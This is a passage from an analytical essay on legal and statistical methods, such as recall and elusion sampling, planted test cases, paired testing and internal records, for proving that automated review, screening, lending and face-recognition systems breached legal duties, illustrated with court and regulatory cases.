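The software in this example has an elusion rate of 60/2,000, or 3%. A bank monitor with the same elusion rate, and the same 1,000 relevant customers among its alerts, would have a recall of about 3%. Counting only the sampling error among the excluded documents, the software's recall lies between about 74% and 82%, a much narrower range than the 19% to 58% for the bank. Lawyers can rely on samples of a few thousand because responsive documents are usually far more common than money launderers.

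### A search that sampling showed to be inadequate

Sampling exposed a plainly inadequate search in a Delaware trade-secrets case, though the search used keywords chosen by people rather than a learned system. Laster and Emory (2025), in *WorkCo, Inc. v. LiquiFi, Inc*, record that the defendant, LiquiFi, reviewed more than 12,000 documents that matched its keywords and handed over 332. It refused to search an earlier period because less than 1% of a sample of documents from those months that matched the plaintiff's keywords were responsive.

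The judge, Vice Chancellor Laster, doubted that LiquiFi had made a reasonable effort and appointed Tara Emory as special magistrate to sort out the search. Later sampling showed that only 2.5% to 3% of LiquiFi's documents were responsive, so both sides' keywords did about as well as picking documents at random. LiquiFi's first production contained less than 4% of the responsive documents it held.

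LiquiFi's new lawyers then combined targeted searches with TAR and produced 8,267 responsive documents, 4,319 of which TAR found. Samples of the unreviewed documents gave recall estimates between 88% and 98%, and Emory called the new search reasonable. Although the plaintiff was right that the earlier search had failed, Emory recommended rejecting its motion because the keywords it asked the court to impose were no better than the old ones.

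WorkCo also shows that an elusion rate can mean little by itself. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the rules for AI review that the parties in James v. Cerebras agreed on in July 2026. They settled on a sample of the excluded documents at 95% confidence, with a margin of two points, and expected the elusion rate not to exceed 3%. LiquiFi's first search missed about 96% of the responsive documents, but so few documents were responsive that its elusion rate would have been about 3% or less, which could have met the Cerebras ceiling.

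An elusion test of this kind also leaves out documents that a person read and wrongly rejected (4,000 in the invented example above). The same weakness came up in litigation over insulin prices. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that the pharmacy company Express Scripts and the plaintiffs disagreed about how to train the company's TAR model, when to stop reviewing and how to validate the results. One question was whether to test the whole process or only the excluded documents. According to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*, Judge Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' choice of metrics on the company but required validation to cover more than a limited subset.

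### Generative AI as the reviewer

In newer systems, lawyers write instructions in ordinary language and a language model classifies each document as responsive or not. Nobody has to mark a training set first. Lawyers mostly used TAR to choose which documents to read, but generative AI can make the responsiveness decision itself.

Litigants began by borrowing the older tests. In EEOC v. Tesla, a suit by the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the parties proposed a protocol under which they would try to agree on a statistically sound way to measure recall if software replaced lawyers' review. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) quotes the clause, which sets no minimum recall.

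In Schulte v. LinkedIn, LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that an AI tool, Relativity aiR, was making the final decisions in its document review and that people were checking samples. Neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether this was permissible (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 1 July 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). LinkedIn had already disclosed what the existing order in the case required. To get more, the plaintiffs had to show a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced, but they had pointed only to the fact that the AI would review just 204,444 documents.

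This places a heavy burden on the challenger. The elusion estimate is the most direct evidence of what the software missed, but the plaintiffs could not see it without other evidence that something was missed. A witness may mention an email the plaintiffs never received, or a month of correspondence may be absent, but a review that missed documents evenly would leave no such trace. The court reasoned that inquiries into the other side's search rarely justify their cost, which is a fair concern when each dispute about software can lead to its own litigation within the case. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) still regards elusion, precision and recall as important parts of a defensible review, even if opponents cannot obtain them on speculation alone.

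The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection and competition regulator, did better the next day in the same federal district. It was suing Uber, which used TAR with a target recall of 75%. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), the FTC thought Uber was on course to produce only about 72,000 documents from its employees' files, while Uber expected about 156,000. The FTC asked the court to raise the target to 85% and order a sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive.

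Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to change the 75% target 11 days before the production deadline. He refused only because the request came too late, and he did not rule that 75% was sufficient. He ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 rejected documents from the first training set. Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents as responsive, and the parties disagreed over whether the search terms were too broad or the reviewers too strict. The judge saw "no real way to answer that question without data".

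Unlike the plaintiffs in Schulte, the FTC had identified a particular step that might have gone wrong, and a small sample could test it. The existing rules in each case also mattered. Berman and colleagues suggest that Beeler's ruling may depend on the disclosure terms the parties had already negotiated, and that courts may reach different conclusions in cases without such terms.

Some judges require validation before any deficiency appears. Judge Bates held in 2026 that courts routinely require it so that the receiving party can be confident the production is substantially complete. "Otherwise, discovery would be a black box", Bates wrote, according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs* (2026). Bates allowed TAR only under a protocol agreed in advance. In effect, the firm that wants to use a learned system must show that it works, whereas Peck and Beeler left it to the challenger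 to show a failure.

### MiDAS and the errors among flagged cases

Michigan's unemployment agency found one of the starkest error rates for an automated system when it checked its own past decisions. In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which applied hand-written rules, not a learned model. When a claimant's statements did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The state then reclaimed the benefits and added a penalty of up to four times the amount.

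Fraud under Michigan law requires an intentional false statement. A mismatch between two records is weak evidence of intent because it can result from an employer's mistake or a misunderstood form. Silence adds little to that evidence.

Claimants sued, and the agency stopped making these automatic findings in 2015. Officials then re-examined old cases by hand. In a first batch of 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, they found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). In 2017 the agency published totals for 62,784 fraud findings. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. In total, roughly 44,000 accusations were mistaken.

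The well-known 93% figure describes only the first batch, which was not a random sample of the rest. The 85% figure is the better one for findings that the software made alone. Neither figure has any sampling error, because officials checked all the cases instead of extrapolating from a few. An outside enforcer would not have needed to check them all. If it had drawn 50 findings at random and found 46 of them wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would have run from about 81% to 98%. Common errors are easy to prove with a small sample this way, but a monitor's rare misses are not.

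The review measured only false positives, not how many fraudulent claims MiDAS missed. A person whom officials cleared of fraud might still have owed money claimed by mistake. The lawsuits did not depend mainly on the error rate. The claimants argued that the state had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing, which would have been unlawful even if most of the accusations had been correct. The error rate showed how much harm the lack of hearings had done. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claimants to seek damages from the state, which later agreed to pay $20 million.

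Plaintiffs elsewhere rely on error rates from a less complete check. In a Minnesota suit, elderly patients allege that an insurer denied them necessary care by using an AI model that it knew had "a 90% error rate". In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted some of their document requests, according to Law360's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The complaint's figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and very few patients appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, 200 patients appeal and 180 succeed. The 90% rate applies only to those 200, who probably had better cases than most. The error rate for the other 99,800 could be far lower, and only a random sample of them would reveal it.

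### The figure that the law does not supply

An enforcer with a sound estimate of recall still has to say how much recall the duty required. Principles-based duties, such as Rule 26(g) and the Dutch rules on monitoring bank customers, do not set a figure. The 70% to 80% in the Broiler Chicken order was a guide for one case, and the 75% in Uber's review was a target for another. Both figures applied to document review, where missing a duplicate email may do no harm. They cannot simply be applied to a bank, where a single missed customer may be a major launderer.

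A regulator could publish a minimum recall, but that would turn the open standard into a precise rule, and a firm could meet it by finding many trivial cases while missing the serious ones. If the regulator sets the minimum only after seeing the sample, the firm can object, as the Dutch gambling operator did, that nobody told it what the law required. The recall estimate is most useful to an enforcer when recall is too low for any reasonable reading of the duty, as at LiquiFi, or when the firm missed its own published target. The recall of the human procedure that the software replaced is another possible yardstick, but someone has to measure that too.

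Reviewers also disagree about which cases are relevant, and every figure in the calculation depends on their judgments. Emory wrote in the WorkCo report that parties' views of what is responsive are "inherently subjective" and can differ widely even when held in good faith. LiquiFi, for example, had not thought that the plaintiff's requests covered its hiring for other posts. Peck mentions an earlier lawsuit between Bridgestone and IBM in which some training documents that reviewers had marked non-responsive proved to be responsive.

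Such errors can spread through a learned system. If the FTC had found 15 wrongly rejected documents among Uber's 300, the error rate would have been only 5%. But Uber's reviewers accepted just 10 documents in every 100. If they wrongly rejected 5% of the other 90, they missed 4.5 more and caught only 69% of what they should have. A model that learned their narrow reading, and found 75% of the documents they would have accepted and none of the others, would have a true recall of about 52%. A validation test by the same reviewers would still show a recall of 75%.

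The problem is worse when relevant cases are rare. Suppose the reviewer of the bank's 3,000 unflagged customers wrongly marks one innocent customer in 1,000 as relevant. Even that low error rate would account for about three of the six customers found. If a second reviewer accepts only three, the estimated recall rises from 34% to 50%. If the second reviewer is stricter with the bank and finds 12, it falls to 20%. Disagreement between two competent reviewers can move the estimate about as far as chance does, and the confidence interval does not account for that disagreement.

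Blind review reduces this problem, and so does letting both sides see the disputed cases. In 2025 a court hearing passengers' claims against Uber let the company examine samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity and contest their lawyers' decisions on relevance, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. Under the Broiler Chicken protocol, the other side similarly received the missed documents along with the recall estimate. An enforcer who presents six missed customers to a court can likewise disclose the cases and explain why the bank should have reported each customer. If the bank can innocently explain three of them, the estimate changes, and a breach that seemed likely may no longer be provable to the standard required for a fine.

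## Evidence from planted test cases and better alternatives

An enforcer that invents its own test cases can avoid the disagreements between reviewers that make error rates on real customers uncertain. For example, if a supervisor gives a bank's software an invented customer whose name is on an official sanctions list, nobody can dispute that the software should raise an alert.

Planted cases also help when relevant cases are rare. In the UK, firms must freeze the assets of people on the government's sanctions list. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a report by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), states that 95% of the firms that described their screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022. A random sample of such a firm's customers would probably contain no sanctioned person, but a tester who plants 500 names has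 500 relevant cases. If the software catches 400, its recall on those cases is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 83%.

### Planted names in sanctions screening

In July 2022, after the UK had imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia, the FCA indicated that it had begun to test firms' screening software this way. According to the trade association UK Finance, the FCA supplies a synthetic data set, which firms load into their own systems. The FCA built the testing tool itself and named it the Sanctions Screening Tool.

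By September 2023 the FCA had assessed more than 90 firms, using the tool alongside other reviews and tips about particular firms. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) reported that some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official list, and that some firms could not justify the omissions. Other systems missed people whose names differed slightly from the listed version. Some raised so many false positives that staff struggled to review them.

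The 2026 report covers more than 150 firms. When the planted name matched the list exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right person or organisation, compared with 75% when the FCA had altered the name slightly. Both figures improved as testing went on.

These percentages resemble precision more than recall, because they are based on alerts and leave out any planted name that produced none. If the FCA planted 1,000 names and a system raised 700 alerts, of which 630 were right, the system would score 90% on the FCA's measure but would have caught only 63% of the names.

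The reasons for the misses are more useful to an enforcer. Some systems scored a name below the match threshold when it included a title or honorific. Others excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default, or failed on names longer than the system's character limit. Anyone can reproduce these faults by entering the name again. In several cases the firm had to ask its software vendor why no alert had appeared, which weakens any claim that it controlled its own screening. The faults lay in name-matching rules and settings, not in learned models.

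How much a planted case proves depends on the duty. The FCA expects firms to have adequate systems and controls, so if a firm's software misses a planted name from a sanctions list, that is direct evidence about its systems, even if no sanctioned person ever became a customer. The Dutch duty at issue in the bunq cases concerns a bank's knowledge of each actual customer, so an invented customer cannot prove a breach of it. But in its first case against bunq, the supervisor DNB could have used planted cases to help show that the bank's standard profile was inadequate. It could have invented launderers who stayed within the profile's limits, making perhaps 140 payments a month, and counted how many bunq's monitoring caught.

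The FCA has mostly used its test results to make firms improve. It gives them feedback, and it can appoint outside experts, restrict a firm's business or take enforcement action. Neither report mentions a fine based on planted names.

### Pairs that differ in one trait

Paired testing uses planted cases to look for unequal treatment. The tester submits two applications that are identical except for one trait, such as the applicant's sex or college, and compares the answers. American civil rights groups have long sent pairs of people to landlords for this purpose.

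A single pair of test applications that differ in one detail can be enough to show that scoring software responds to that detail, because most such software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. For example, a lender's software might offer a loan at 14% to a graduate of one college and at 16% to the same applicant with another college on the form. If it offers the same rates when the tester submits each application again, the college made the difference. Testing a human decision-maker takes many pairs, because a clerk might treat two identical applicants differently on different days.

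That difference is harder to connect to a trait the law protects, because lenders' models seldom have a field for race. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared the loan terms of otherwise similar applicants from different colleges on Upstart, a lending platform that uses machine learning. It concluded that applicants from colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more because of where they had studied. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and adjusted its data so that minority-serving colleges had, on average, the same graduate incomes as other colleges.

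A matched pair of test applications shows that a trait affects a decision, but not how many people are affected or whether the lender had a good reason to use the trait. It can also miss discrimination that comes from several features together. A model might give applicants the same score when only their college or only their postcode differs, but a lower score when both differ. To detect that, an enforcer has to compare results across many applicants.

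### The old procedure as a yardstick

Whether a firm met a duty of reasonable care often depends on what else it could have done. It might have kept the former human procedure, bought a rival product or changed a setting in the system it had. A tester can compare these options by putting the same planted cases through each of them.

Suppose a tester plants 500 names that a bank should catch. The bank's old manual procedure catches 425 of them and its new system catches 400.

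| | System catches | System misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People catch | 365 | 60 | 425 |
| People miss | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the cases on which the two methods disagree. There are 95 of these. If the methods were equally good, each would win about half, but people won 60 and the system 35. The test statistic is

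χ² = (60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625 / 95 ≈ 6.6

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100 tests. The shortfall is five percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 8.8. Had the tester given people and software different sets of 500 names, the same totals would have produced a p-value of about 0.04, because one set might have been harder than the other.

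The shortfall is therefore real, at least for these names. But it proves a breach only if the duty requires at least the old level, and words such as "adequate" do not set that minimum.

Under a duty of care, the enforcer can still ask what the bank gained in exchange for the 25 lost names. The answer may favour the bank if its clerks had time to check only half of all payments. They would then have caught about 43% of the sanctioned names passing through the bank, while a system that checks every payment would catch 80%. A test that gives the clerks all 500 names does not measure this advantage.

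Showing that a better setting was available is often stronger evidence than comparing the system with the old procedure. Suppose 30 of the 60 names that only people caught included a title, and the vendor could change the software in an afternoon to ignore titles. The system would then catch 430 names, more than the clerks did. A bank that knew of the problem and left the setting alone would struggle to argue that this was reasonable. The tester would also have to run ordinary names through the changed system to count the false positives the change adds, because the planted names are all sanctioned.

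The old procedure may also have been unlawful. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of its settlement with the student lender Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's underwriters could override its models' recommendations until 2018 without any written policy on exceptions, and that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. Earnest then designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate past decisions that the state considered arbitrary and unfair. If the state was right, the more closely the model matched those decisions, the worse it was. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle in July 2025, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

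### Upstart and the cost of a fairer model

The comparison with alternatives is most developed in American discrimination law. Under disparate impact doctrine, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. The claimant first shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the defendant then shows that it serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that meets the same need with less harm to the group.

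Upstart's models became a detailed public test of this last step. In December 2020 the company agreed with the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax act as independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor was to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. The parties later disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still meet that requirement.

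The monitor divided each group's approval rate by that of white applicants. If a lender approved 36% of one group and 45% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.80. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as justifying a search for alternatives, and the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The monitor found no evidence that individual variables in the model were close proxies for race.

It then trained many versions of the model, leaving out different combinations of variables and adjusting the training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of them, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measured accuracy with an error score that covers both default and early repayment, where lower is better.

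| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | improved | at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | up 3.7% | up 10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | down 3.6% | down 12.2% |

To decide whether a loss was acceptable, the monitor measured how much the score of Upstart's own model varied across five separate portions of the data. The average score had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it put the model into use, so an alternative within 10 points could serve the company's needs equally well. Model 2 passed this test and Model 4 failed it.

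Upstart compared the two models on the same portions of data, much as McNemar's test compares people and software on the same names. An invented example shows why the methods give different answers.

| Portion of data | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 990 | 995 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,006 | 6 |
| 4 | 1,010 | 1,015 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,035 | 5 |
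| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of 10 points, so the monitor would regard an alternative that is five points worse as comparable. But the alternative is worse by nearly the same amount on every portion, so the average difference has a standard error of only about 0.3. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

Upstart had the better method for testing whether the alternative was less accurate. Some portions of the data are harder to predict than others, but this affects both models, so it has little bearing on the gap between them. The monitor's range also narrows with more testing. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart used, the monitor calculated a range of about five points instead of 10, and Model 2 barely fell within it. With enough data, almost no alternative would pass, although a given loss of accuracy would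 cost the business the same.

The monitor was right, however, that a measurable loss may not matter in practice, and it had other evidence for this. It trained a stand-in for Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five portions. The monitor was cautious about this result, partly because it had used later data to choose the alternative's variables. Model 2 also predicted default as well as Upstart's model did. Its loss of accuracy therefore seems to have come mainly from predicting early repayment, which affects an investor's profit but does not put borrowers in difficulty.

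American law has no precise standard for how good an alternative must be. Some courts require it to be "equally effective". Federal examiners' guidance uses "approximately equally effective", and under the housing department's rule, another practice need only be able to serve the lender's interests. The monitor knew of no judgment on comparable facts and conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

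An enforcer in this position would do better to point to accuracy losses that the lender tolerates elsewhere. The monitor noted that some lenders let an accuracy measure fall by 5% before they rebuild a model, and would find it hard to call a similar fall unacceptable when it made lending fairer. Upstart typically replaced its model only if the new one was at least one point better, so it could hardly have objected to losing half a point. But Model 2 lost nearly five points, and the monitor's estimate that this would cost investors 3.6% of their profit gave Upstart a real argument. That estimate assumed that Upstart's existing predictions were correct, which the monitor did not believe.

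Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, never resolved their disagreement. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor wrote that Upstart had adopted nearly all of its recommendations, but not this one. It warned that lenders would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it had to match the existing model's performance exactly, since developers have already tuned the existing model to do best on the chosen measure. Upstart offered its own method of finding alternatives, but the monitor did not validate it, according to the joint statement Upstart published. The monitor reached no conclusion on whether Upstart had broken the law.

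### Alternatives in later enforcement

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, went further and built alternatives itself. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that examiners found Black and Hispanic credit card applicants fared worse than white applicants under several lenders' scoring models, some of which were built with machine learning. The examiners applied freely available debiasing software to the models while keeping the lenders' credit strategy and learning algorithm. For most of the models, they found a version that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully with comparable accuracy.

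This evidence makes it difficult for a lender to claim that no alternative existed, because the examiners started from the lender's own model. But the CFPB did not name the lenders or state how much accuracy counted as comparable, so its findings do not settle the question that divided Upstart and its monitor. It directed the lenders to search for alternatives, document the business need that each model serves, and set benchmarks for judging whether the model meets that need, but it did not order any lender to adopt a particular model. Once a lender has recorded a benchmark, it can no longer choose a stricter one after somebody finds a fairer model.

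The CFPB has since abandoned the approach. In April 2026 it finalised a rule, effective 21 July 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, no longer covers disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), written when the rule was published, said it was unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

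An alternative model can still prove a breach in other cases. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and under some state laws, including New Jersey's. The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, and Upstart's models were built to price personal loans.

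Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest without presenting an alternative model. The company's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. Until September 2017 it included the average default rate at the applicant's college, and the state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Because Earnest settled, the state did not have to show a court that a scorecard without the college's default rate would have predicted repayment well enough.

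### Unrealistic cases and outdated versions

A firm can object that planted cases do not resemble real ones. Even if each case is realistic, the mix matters. In the earlier example, half of the 500 names might have matched the sanctions list exactly, while the tester had altered the other half.

| | Exact names (250) | Altered names (250) | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by people | 225 (90%) | 200 (80%) | 425 (85%) |
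| Caught by the system | 245 (98%) | 155 (62%) | 400 (80%) |

If only one in ten of the sanctioned names that reach the bank is an altered version, people would catch 89% of the sanctioned names and the system about 94%, even though the system did worse in the test. People would catch more only if altered names make up more than about 31% of real cases. The enforcer therefore has to justify the test's mix of altered and unaltered names, perhaps with past cases of evasion, or report results for each type separately. The low p-value does not justify the mix, because it measures only the effect of chance on the names in the test.

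The objection is weaker when the failure is simple. If a bank's software misses a name written exactly as it appears on the official list, the bank can't complain that the name is unrealistic. The objection is stronger in transaction monitoring, where the tester has to invent months of payments and can include only the laundering methods it knows about. A learned system may also rely on details the tester left out, such as how often a customer logs in, and give the invented customer a score that no real launderer would receive. Comparing such a system with a human procedure is also difficult. To test whether asking about the purpose of an account works better than bunq's profile, the tester would have to decide what the invented launderer answers, and that choice would largely decide the result.

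Firms can also object that the enforcer tested the wrong version of a model. Upstart updated its model before its monitor had finished the analysis, so the monitor could not recommend that the company adopt Model 2, its alternative to the older version. It recommended instead that Upstart run the same search for alternatives on every later update. That is a sensible remedy for the future. An update does not undo an earlier breach, but a claimant who alleges that a model treated applicants unlawfully in 2021 needs evidence about the 2021 model. The claimant must either obtain an archived copy or show that the later changes did not affect the fault.

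A test of the right version can still miss faults elsewhere in the process. The FCA's 2026 report describes a wholesale bank where a data feed between two internal systems failed, so a set of transactions went unscreened for an extended period. Planted names loaded directly into the screening software would still have produced alerts. To find the fault, a tester would have had to send planted payments through the bank's ordinary payment system and check whether they reached the screening software.

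## Evidence from the firm's own records

A bank can discover a broken data feed without an outside tester by comparing the number of payments it processed with the number its monitoring software received. If it never made the comparison, the lack of any record of one is itself evidence. An enforcer can use audit findings, risk assessments, test results and vendors' letters to establish what a firm knew about its system, what it tested and what it ignored, without seeing the model.

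Records matter more under duties of care and process than under a duty of result. Easton reported in *Citi fined £4.7m for UK sanctions breaches involving Russia* that Britain's sanctions regulator had fined Citibank's London branch for processing 970 payments that breached sanctions. In such a case, the payments are the enforcer's main evidence, although the bank's records may affect the penalty.

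### A test the police never ran

South Wales Police began using live face recognition at public events in May 2017. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software called NeoFace Watch turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, the software raised an alert, and an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. NEC, which makes the software, trained it on images of faces. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces over about 50 deployments.

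Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the practice in court. One ground was the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether the software worked less well for women or for people from ethnic minorities. The first court dismissed the claim in 2019 and saw "an air of unreality" in this argument, because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased.

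The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It agreed that nobody had shown bias in this software, but thought the lower court had reasoned in the wrong order. The duty concerns process, and its purpose is to stop an authority from overlooking information it ought to consider. The force therefore had to take reasonable steps to find out about possible bias.

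The force relied on having an officer check every alert. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that checking individual alerts did not establish whether the software was biased. The force also relied on a police constable's review of 290 alerts.

| Alerts | Total | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
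| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

The constable described 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones as "white north European", and concluded that there was no sign of bias. The court rejected this conclusion because the constable did not know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert.

The same false alerts can imply different error rates for each group, depending on who walked past. The constable's percentages imply that about 205 of the 208 false alerts concerned white people and three concerned others. If 100,000 people walked past and 2,000 of them were not white, the software would have wrongly flagged 0.15% of that group and 0.21% of the white group. If only 500 were not white, it would have wrongly flagged 0.6% of them, nearly three times the white rate. In either case, three false alerts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

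The figures for women were a better reason to investigate, since precision was about half what it was for men. The constable attributed many of the false alerts for women to two people on the watchlist with unusually generic faces. Low precision does not prove bias either, because perhaps few wanted women passed the cameras, but the gap was still grounds for a proper test.

The force could not reconstruct the missing numbers because the system immediately deleted unmatched faces to protect privacy. The court accepted this but held that the software still needed testing. The force could, for example, have run the software on photographs of people whose sex and ethnicity it already knew.

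A manager from the NEC group gave evidence that the training images contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not disclose their exact make-up because it was commercially sensitive. Bridges's expert replied that such a general assurance could not rule out bias. The court declined to choose between the experts, but noted that the force had obtained the manager's statement only to answer the lawsuit and that a public body cannot delegate this duty to its supplier. The supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but it prevented the force from meeting its duty.

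Bridges won on this ground and on others concerning privacy and data protection, and the court declared the force's use of the system unlawful. Neither side asked for any other remedy. Proving that the force had not checked for bias was much easier than proving bias, but the ruling achieved less. The force could have met the equality duty without changing its software or cameras if it had commissioned a competent test that found no bias. Even a test that found bias would not by itself have shown a breach of this duty, because a public body that has properly considered the effects may decide how much weight to give them. Bridges would then have needed to rely on the separate ban on discrimination.

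### Rite Aid's omissions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to allege more when it sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, because it relied on a general ban on unfair commercial practices. Mondaq's *The Crackdown Commences* explains that failing to test software is not in itself unlawful under this ban. The practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC therefore had to connect Rite Aid's omissions to people who had been harmed.

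Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of past crimes there. According to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, most entries in Rite Aid's database came with instructions for staff to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. A false alert could therefore publicly humiliate an innocent customer.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers for their test results. The suppliers had disclaimed the accuracy of their matches. Rite Aid also allegedly used poor photographs, trained its staff badly and never tracked how many alerts were false. In its complaint, the FTC repeatedly accused Rite Aid of failing to take "reasonable steps", and so in practice treated the ban on unfairness much like a duty of care.

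Rite Aid could have spotted some of the alleged errors in its own alert logs. The FTC alleged that the software flagged the same person in dozens of shops across the United States, and matched customers with people whom staff had added to the database thousands of miles away. Such alerts are suspect even if nobody knows who the customer is. The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

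A supplier's disclaimer is weak evidence by itself, because disclaimers are common in software contracts. It becomes stronger when the customer then uses the product for something risky without doing its own checks. Rite Aid could then hardly claim to have relied on the supplier's assurances.

Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) reports that the FTC filed the case in a federal court in Pennsylvania on 19 December 2023, along with a claim about the security of customers' personal information. According to Zboraj's *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*, Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but settled and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether the missing tests had caused the injuries. Rite Aid could have argued that any face recognition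 system makes mistakes, and that a tested one might have flagged some of the same customers.

### Warnings inside British banks

Prickett (2026) wrote in *Control failures cost U.K. financial firms over $1.35B in five years* that compliance risks were still rising. The FCA, the U.K. financial regulator, has brought several cases over automated monitoring and screening, and its published notices quote heavily from the banks' own reports.

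The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) fining HSBC £63.9 million contains the longest list of warnings. The Money Laundering Regulations 2007 required banks to have "appropriate and risk-sensitive" policies and procedures for monitoring customers. HSBC's main system applied hand-written rules to about 270 million transactions a month, and it used the same six rules from 2002 until 2016.

An internal report in 2010 found that staff had not done some of the system's maintenance since 2002. In 2011 an outside reviewer appointed by the regulator reported that the system had more than 2.8 million threshold settings, which were almost impossible to test in full, and recommended far fewer. HSBC began a review in late 2012, but problems with the system's data delayed it. Another outside report in 2014 found that the bank still had no defined process for adjusting the thresholds. By 2016, more than three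 quarters of the thresholds had not changed since 2012 or earlier.

Each report made the next year's inaction harder to defend. A careful bank might not have noticed in 2009 that its thresholds were out of date, but after 2011 HSBC could not claim to be unaware of the problem. However, the FCA accepted that the repairs were large and complicated, and it had agreed to the bank's timetable. HSBC's defence would therefore have been that it was fixing the system as fast as it reasonably could, and the reports alone do not disprove that.

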